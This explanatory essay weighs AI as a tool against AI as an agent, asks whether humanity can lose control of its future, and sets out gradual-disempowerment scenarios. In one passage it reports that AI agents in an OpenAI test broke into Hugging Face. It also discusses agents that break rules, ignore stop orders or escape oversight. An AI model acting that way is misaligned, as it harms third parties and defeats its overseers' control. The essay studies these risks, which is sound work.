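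Narayanan thinks the framework is correct unless there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes this possibility seriously but does not expect it to make human work unnecessary overnight. His example is medicine, where a new treatment can need 10 to 15 years of trials however clever its inventor is.

### When the tool does something nobody asked for

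Critics reply that calling a capable AI system a tool can hide a danger. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay that AI tools tend to become agents, because a system that acts by itself is worth more than one that waits for a person to approve each step. A company may therefore still call its system a tool after it has become an agent. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, objected in 2025 that professionals were already using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to adapt.

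Slow adoption also gives little protection against accidents during development. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test at OpenAI. They could do harm before anyone rearranged a factory or changed a labour law. Better access limits may have stopped the attack, as Narayanan and Kapoor could argue, but a company will set such limits only if it expects its system to look for ways around them, which means thinking of the system as something that pursues goals.

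The crane comparison has a weakness too. A crane doesn't choose where to put its load, and its operator can see at once when something goes wrong. Shaw and Nave's experiments with puzzles suggest that people who work with AI often can't. According to AI as Normal Technology, the accuracy of leading models rose dramatically over about two years, but their reliability, which includes giving consistent results and failing safely, rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan concludes from this that AI will assist workers for now and not replace them, but it is also a reason to worry about companies that replace them anyway.

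The two sides disagree less about what to do than their slogans suggest. In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with members of the AI Futures Project in *Asterisk* magazine. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until much stronger systems arrived, that such systems would not be normal if they arrived soon, and that AI should not make important decisions or control critical systems. They still disagree about how soon the stronger AI might arrive.

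### Two opposite mistakes

If people treat a tool as an agent, they neglect its owners. A tenant whose landlord says that the algorithm raised her rent may argue about whether the algorithm is accurate, when she should be asking who set it to maximise income. Köbis and colleagues mention a real rent-setting program that was involved in unlawful price fixing. Its makers had advertised it as a way to take every opportunity to raise prices, and blaming the program would ignore the makers' choices. People may also try to give a system good values when it would be easier to limit what it can do.

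If people treat an agent as a tool, they neglect what it may do without instructions. They test whether it can do its job but not whether it will break rules to do so. They give it passwords it doesn't need and assume it will stop when they tell it to. After an accident, they look for a human culprit when part of the explanation is how the agent pursued its task. The owner may be just as responsible as before, but knowing who is responsible does not prevent another accident.

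With most of today's technology, such as feeds, pricing software and navigation apps, people probably mistake a tool for an agent more often than the reverse. The harm from this mistake builds slowly, and courts and voters can often correct it by holding the owners to account. Treating an AI system that acts by itself as a tool is more dangerous, because some of the harm may be impossible to undo by the time anyone notices, and the danger grows as these systems become more capable.

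Speakers can avoid both mistakes in one sentence. "AI attacked Hugging Face" leaves out the company, and "OpenAI had a security problem" leaves out what the agents did. "OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI was running" is longer, but people who hear it know whom to question and what kind of system to guard against.

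## Whether humanity can lose control it never had

People who warn that humanity may lose control of its future assume that it has some control now. Several writers doubt this, because nobody planned the course of history and inventors direct technology less than they think. If these writers are right, the warnings are either mistaken or badly worded.

### The argument in six steps

In *Are We Losing Control?*, Edward Lee (2021) looks back on 40 years as an engineer. For most of that time he thought of his programs as his own creations, but he now thinks engineers are more like "agents of mutation" in an evolutionary process. An engineer changes something, but her programming tools shape the result more than her deliberate decisions do, and its success depends largely on the people who adopt it. Lee quotes the French philosopher Alain, who observed that boatbuilders in Brittany copy the fishing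 boats that come back and never one that sank, so one could say that the sea designs the boats. Lee suggests that teenagers may have shaped Facebook more than its engineers did in the same way. Facebook also changes its users, who then change Facebook, so people and technology evolve together. Lee finds it absurd to imagine 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything, and he answers the question in his title by saying that we can't lose control because we never had it.

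In *No One Rules The World*, the economist Robin Hanson writes that when he gives talks about a strange future, people often tell him it can't happen because most people wouldn't want it. They seem to think of the future as an average of everybody's wishes. Hanson replies that people find it hard to act together even when they agree, and that the world already has many features that most people dislike. New technology has mostly appeared whenever someone somewhere wanted it enough, whatever everyone else thought.

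Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argues that no generation gets to choose the future as long as competition is strong or random changes add up. He notes that nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that powerful states, widespread slavery, more disease and stricter social ranks would follow. Nobody really chose the industrial world either.

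Together these claims make up the following argument:

1. Humanity controls its future only if people choose the main direction of history and their choice brings it about.
2. Nobody chose the main changes so far, including farming, the state and industry.
3. These changes came from countless local decisions, while competition and chance determined which of them lasted. New technology still spreads in this way.
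4. So humanity has never controlled its future.
5. Nobody can lose what they never had.
6. So humanity cannot lose control of its future.

None of the three defends every step. Hanson supports the second and third and doesn't discuss the loss of control. Garfinkel accepts something close to the fourth, but he thinks the dangers behind the warnings could be real and wants people to describe them better. Lee goes as far as the sixth, but adds that people can change the direction of the process with gentle nudges, as they can with a supertanker.

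Lee's comparison with evolution is only partly right. Mutations happen whether or not they help the organism, whereas a boatbuilder can see that a hull will leak before the boat goes to sea. People can also change what survives. If a harbour authority bans boats without life jackets from leaving, the sea is no longer the only thing selecting boats. Lee accepts this, since he thinks that laws and public education can change the outcome. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that designers foresee what their inventions will lead to, but it gives little reason to think that designers and voters make no difference.

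### Whose control, and how much

The first four steps are about humanity as a whole, so they don't show that a person, a company or a country has no control to lose. Nobody controls how the English language changes, but someone who has a stroke can still lose her speech. Nobody controlled the course of world history in 1519, but the Aztec rulers lost control of their own empire within about two years. Similarly, a family can lose the ability to plan its life when software wrongly flags it for fraud, even if humanity was never in charge.

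Even for humanity as a whole, control comes in degrees. Chin and colleagues discuss two theorists, Watson and Brezovec, who regard control over society as a fantasy. On their view, outsiders can only disturb a social system, and should learn how it works and shape its conditions instead of giving it orders. Chin and colleagues reply that this comes close to what they mean by control, and that if we refuse to call it control, we can't distinguish someone who can steer a system towards her goals from someone who can't. The captain of Lee's supertanker, for example, can turn the ship only slowly, but she has some control over it and would lose that control if the rudder broke.

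*The Choice Transition* (Cotton-Barratt and Douglas, 2024) gives three reasons why people don't choose the long-run course of history: they understand too little about the effects of their actions, most of them care more about the near future, and they find it hard to cooperate. All three are matters of degree. The paper also lists several deliberate attempts to shape the world, such as the campaign to abolish slavery and the founding of the United Nations. Some of these succeeded to a significant extent, and all had important consequences that nobody expected. The eradication of smallpox by 1980 and the ban on the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer are clearer successes.

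The argument therefore depends on a very demanding first step. If control means choosing the main direction of history, humanity has probably never had it and so trivially can't lose it. But people could still lose the partial control that let them wipe out smallpox. If that counts as control, the fourth step is false.

The fifth step also has a problem. A girl whose guardian gambles away her inheritance before she comes of age never controlled the money, but she has still lost the chance to control it. Humanity might similarly lose a chance to control its future later. How bad that would be depends on how likely people were to use the chance and whether they would have used it well.

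### Three sharper worries

Garfinkel suggests three more precise versions of the fear that humanity could lose control of its future because of AI. The first is that even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives and the world around them. The second is that people's preferences might go unsatisfied to an unusual degree. The third is that humanity may have a rare opportunity to take control, by coordinating strongly and making some decisions permanent, and might miss it. Nobody chose farming, so it is a useful comparison for an economy in which AI systems do most of the work and make most of the decisions.

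Farming reduced many people's influence over their own lives. A forager who fell out with his neighbours could often join another band, while a peasant who left his field might starve. But the kings and priests who lived off the harvest had more power over other people than any forager. An economy run by AI could be worse, because its systems might act too fast, or in ways too complicated, for even a president or a billionaire to direct. Garfinkel uses the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in a simulated world, to distinguish losing control over one's own life from losing control of history. The people in the film may have almost as much control over the long-run future as hunter-gatherers did, but far less over their own lives.

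Farming did badly at satisfying people's preferences at first. Skeletons from many early farming communities show worse health than those of foragers. An AI economy might do better, since it could make people rich. But satisfying preferences is an unreliable measure of control, because people's preferences change with their circumstances. Someone who has grown up with an AI companion may be satisfied with a life her grandparents would have hated. People could also be miserable in a future they chose freely. Garfinkel therefore separates the question of whether the outcome will be worse from the question of whether people will have less freedom to choose it.

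If anything, farming gave humanity a chance to take control, since farmers fed the cities where people developed writing and science. An economy run by AI could end that chance if people could no longer change how it worked. Some people who share this worry also think that AI will come to direct the future one way or another, so deciding how this happens is humanity's first and last opportunity to take control. This is a stronger claim and so less likely to be true, but it would matter enormously if it were.

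None of the three worries requires AI systems to disobey anyone. Garfinkel compares a missed chance to coordinate with the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The plan failed because of politics, not the bomb's design.

### From less work to less influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* gives the most detailed account of how AI could make these worries come true without a takeover. It also answers the argument that humanity never had control. The economy, the state and culture have usually served people tolerably well, though nobody was in charge of them, because they couldn't function without people. People influence these systems explicitly, by voting and boycotting, and implicitly, by being needed. The paper argues that people underestimate the implicit influence because they have never lived without it. If machines can do what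 people do, that influence could disappear for the first time.

The process begins at work. For over a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to paying for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People can buy coffee because they earn money, and farmers grow it because they want some of that money. Once AI can do a job more cheaply, firms that keep employing people lose business to firms that don't. Workers then receive a smaller share of income, so their wishes have less influence on what firms produce. People may also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which makes those jobs easier to automate.

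Wages are a poor warning sign because they may rise before they fall. *Gradual Disempowerment* presents a simplified model, inspired by Korinek and Suh's simulations, in which wages grow while machines take over some tasks, then collapse before machines have taken over all of them. Even then, people might not become poor if they own shares or the government supports them, but they would direct a shrinking part of the economy. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls this "relative disempowerment", and uses "absolute disempowerment" for a future in which people struggle to meet even their basic needs.

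The state then needs its citizens less as well. Governments have depended on people to pay taxes, run offices and serve as soldiers, and soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. A simple calculation shows how this gives people leverage. Suppose a government cares only about money and gets a share h of its revenue from people's work. A general strike lasting a fraction d of a year costs it a share hd of its annual revenue. It will then accept any one-off demand that costs less than hd. If h is 60%, a three-month strike costs it

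0.60 × 0.25 = 15%

of a year's revenue, so it will agree to a demand that costs 10%. If AI has brought h down to 8%, the same strike costs it only 2%, and it will refuse. Real governments also answer to voters and courts. But *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that even democratic governments rely on widespread voluntary cooperation, which they would need less if AI ran their offices and police forces.

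States that live on oil are the closest existing example. Political scientists call them rentier states, and many give their citizens little say. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, makes the same comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent oil money on jobs and services. These two countries are better evidence for relative disempowerment, since their citizens live fairly well but have little power. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Being a democracy first may have mattered, but Norway also still taxes wages and needs its workers, so it isn't evidence of how a democracy would fare if it needed neither.

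Culture could change in a similar way. Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This protection was weak, and it would weaken further if AI systems could create and spread ideas by themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives an early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Models from other companies can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

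Sharma and colleagues point out that people would probably face competition from other people using AI before they faced it from AI alone. Suppose a journalist lets an assistant draft her articles and has no time to correct whatever doesn't reflect her views. She may still publish more than a colleague who writes every word himself, and gradually win over his readers. Culture would then drift away from what people value, even though every article carried a human name.

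### How the pressures reinforce one another

The economy, the state and culture can keep each other in check, as when governments regulate companies, but those with power in one can also use it to influence the others. *Gradual Disempowerment* mentions the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence laws and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI would have the same reason to do this, and more money to spend on it.

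Solving a problem in one system can also move it to another. Suppose a parliament taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens now depend on a government that no longer depends on their work. The paper describes this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state. The tax proposed in *Position* has this weakness. Its advocates want it passed soon, while governments still have reasons to care about citizens. That is sensible, but a later government without those reasons could keep the tax and cut the payments.

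*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral begins with culture, where people form the values they use to govern everything else. If culture goes wrong, politics goes wrong next, then economic regulation, and AI spreads even faster. It also claims that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted election results. The experiments on X, Facebook and Instagram found at most small shifts in opinion, so they don't support such a strong claim. The spiral also doesn't have to begin with culture, since a company could replace its workers first and the political and cultural effects could follow.

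Humans could lose control even if no machine seeks power. A manager buys software to cut costs, a minister uses it to shorten queues, and a lonely man talks to an AI companion because it never loses patience. Each system could do exactly what its user asks, and the harm would come from the combined effect of many such decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore concludes that making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough to prevent this harm.

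### Whether people would push back

Unlike horses, people can see what is happening and organise against it. Petr Jedlička develops this objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for describing only feedback that makes matters worse. In a real society, growing harm also provokes resistance, which can slow or reverse the process.

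Jedlička's historical examples come from England. In 1811 and 1812, textile workers known as Luddites broke the machines that threatened their livelihoods, and in the early 1830s farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots. He sees early signs of similar resistance today in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to spoil training data, and the 2023 strike by American screenwriters, whose demands included limits on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were.

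Jedlička expects conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost work or independence because of it. He doubts the outcome would be the same everywhere, because the European Union has stricter rules and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government controls companies more tightly. Resistance might even come before the technology people fear. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which people's reactions to the expected arrival of superintelligent AI become strong enough to change how AI develops. A prediction of disempowerment could then help prevent it by provoking resistance.

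Jedlička is right that the scenario pays too little attention to resistance, although *Gradual Disempowerment* does argue that AI surveillance could let governments predict and stop protests, and that companies would use their money to weaken opposition. History supports both sides. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking a capital crime, and the machines stayed. Over the following century, factory workers won shorter hours and the vote, in large part through strikes and unions. But strikes worked because the factories couldn't run without the workers, and *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that AI could take away this kind of power. Whether resistance succeeds may therefore depend on when people push back, because they would have much more leverage while companies and armies still needed them.

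Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would succeed. He accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power and that people may still lose control permanently. He also warns that having escaped earlier dangers doesn't guarantee that societies will escape this one. His argument gives us less reason to expect a smooth, unopposed decline, but not necessarily less reason to expect one with riots along the way.

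### What would make the loss permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, ask what else would have to be true for gradual disempowerment to become a permanent catastrophe. They define permanent disempowerment as a state in which humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction, together with every realistic way of getting it back. People could be healthy and prosperous in that state. The path to it has four stages:

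transfer of important decisions to AI → erosion of people's influence → loss of the means to restore it → permanent disempowerment

Each step from dependence on AI to a permanent loss of influence needs its own argument. People can delegate a great deal and still keep the right to decide, the option of replacing a system, and institutions that can change the rules, so dependence alone doesn't show that they have lost influence. Because people can also regain influence after losing it, even a long period without it doesn't prove that the loss is permanent.

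Suppose the chance that people hand over most important decisions to AI is 90%. If they do, suppose there is a 50% chance that their influence erodes badly and, if that happens, a 20% chance that they lose every means of restoring it. The chance of permanent disempowerment by this path is then

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 9%

These figures are invented, and Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates of their own. But the calculation shows that evidence about whether companies can still take work back from AI is much more informative than news that they are delegating more of it. If it became certain that people would hand over the decisions, the total would rise only from 9% to 10%, whereas doubling the chance of losing every means of restoration would double the total.

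Sienicki and Sienicki also separate how much influence people have now from how likely they are to keep or regain it. Either can be high while the other is low. The people of an occupied country may have almost no say for several years but a good chance of winning it back. A rich society that has handed most decisions to machines may get what it wants every day, yet have little chance of changing course if it wants something else. Opinion polls and living standards would reveal the problem in the first society but not in the second.

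*Gradual Disempowerment* partly explains why the loss could be permanent. People with little money, facing laws too complicated to understand and police who can foresee every protest, would struggle to regain influence. But the paper calls the result global as well as permanent, and it doesn't show that all means of recovery would fail in every country. If Jedlička is right that countries will take different paths, one that left more decisions to humans might help the others recover. It might also fall behind them economically or militarily and be unable to help.

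The paper also proposes ways to measure disempowerment, such as AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and the share of popular films, songs and articles that people still create. These would mostly track the first two stages. To track the third, researchers could record how often people overrule, replace or withdraw an AI system they have come to rely on, how long it takes and what it costs. A government that hadn't managed to replace any important system in ten years would have good reason to worry, even if its citizens were satisfied.

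### If people took control, which people?

AI could also help people choose their future more deliberately than ever before. In *The Choice Transition*, Cotton-Barratt and Douglas describe history as a series of forces. Physics gave rise to life, biological evolution gave rise to humans, and human culture began to change much faster than biology. None of these forces had foresight. People can plan ahead, but so far they have done so mainly for projects such as buildings and vaccination campaigns. They rarely try to decide what international politics should look like in fifty years, and when they do, they often fail.

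Cotton-Barratt and Douglas use the term "deliberate steering" for efforts to bring about large-scale preferences that are far-sighted enough to anticipate new forces. The Choice Transition is the shift to a world in which deliberate steering determines which new forces gain influence. It requires an agent or coalition that understands what is coming, cares about the long term, can coordinate, and has enough power, though not necessarily complete power. They think this transition will very likely happen at some point and nobody is likely to reverse it.

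AI could make it easier for people to coordinate. It could improve forecasts. AI negotiators could work out agreements between thousands of parties and leave people to approve the results. Two companies could show their secrets to a temporary AI system, have it find a fair bargain, and then delete the system. AI inspectors could check whether a rival was keeping an agreement without revealing anything else about its work. Such inspections could make a pause in AI development possible.

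But AI could also leave less room for choice. A company today can follow its owners' values even when this lowers its profits, partly because its competitors need time to expand and their owners have consciences too. AI-run competitors might not be limited in either way. Companies would then have to pursue efficiency and growth or disappear, much as in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Douglas co-wrote. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think the people or organisations these systems serve might eventually agree to end this competition, but not if the systems had escaped their oversight.

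Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think that a democracy with a sufficiently informed electorate could bring about the transition without a single ruler, while leaving most decisions to individuals. But a smaller group can agree more easily, and AI may concentrate power while it improves foresight. Workers who aren't needed have less bargaining power. A project that develops AI much faster than its rivals might gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. A ruler could run a country through AI systems, without deputies who might refuse his orders. The AI systems might even do the steering themselves, with or without human consent.

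Garfinkel's worries can therefore conflict. A small group that took charge of the world's technology would seize the opportunity he fears humanity may miss, but it could leave everyone else with less influence over their lives than before. Humans would be in charge, but it would be misleading to say that humanity had gained control. If control were democratic, each person would still have only a tiny share of it, but could join others to change a decision they disliked.

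Later generations also have an interest in this choice but can't take part in it. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis argued that if one age gained the power to make its descendants whatever it pleased, those descendants would be weaker than their ancestors, however advanced their machines, because someone would already have decided how they would use those machines. The people who steer the Choice Transition could lessen this problem by leaving as many decisions as possible open to revision. They would have to give up some control, because later generations might undo their predecessors' work.

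The framing of the US constitution, one of Cotton-Barratt and Douglas's examples of people trying to shape the future, shows both the danger and a partial remedy. A few dozen men wrote it in 1787, while women and enslaved people had no say. It prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and ruled out amending that clause any earlier. But the framers left later generations a procedure for changing most of the rest, and in 1865, after a civil war, Americans used it to abolish slavery.
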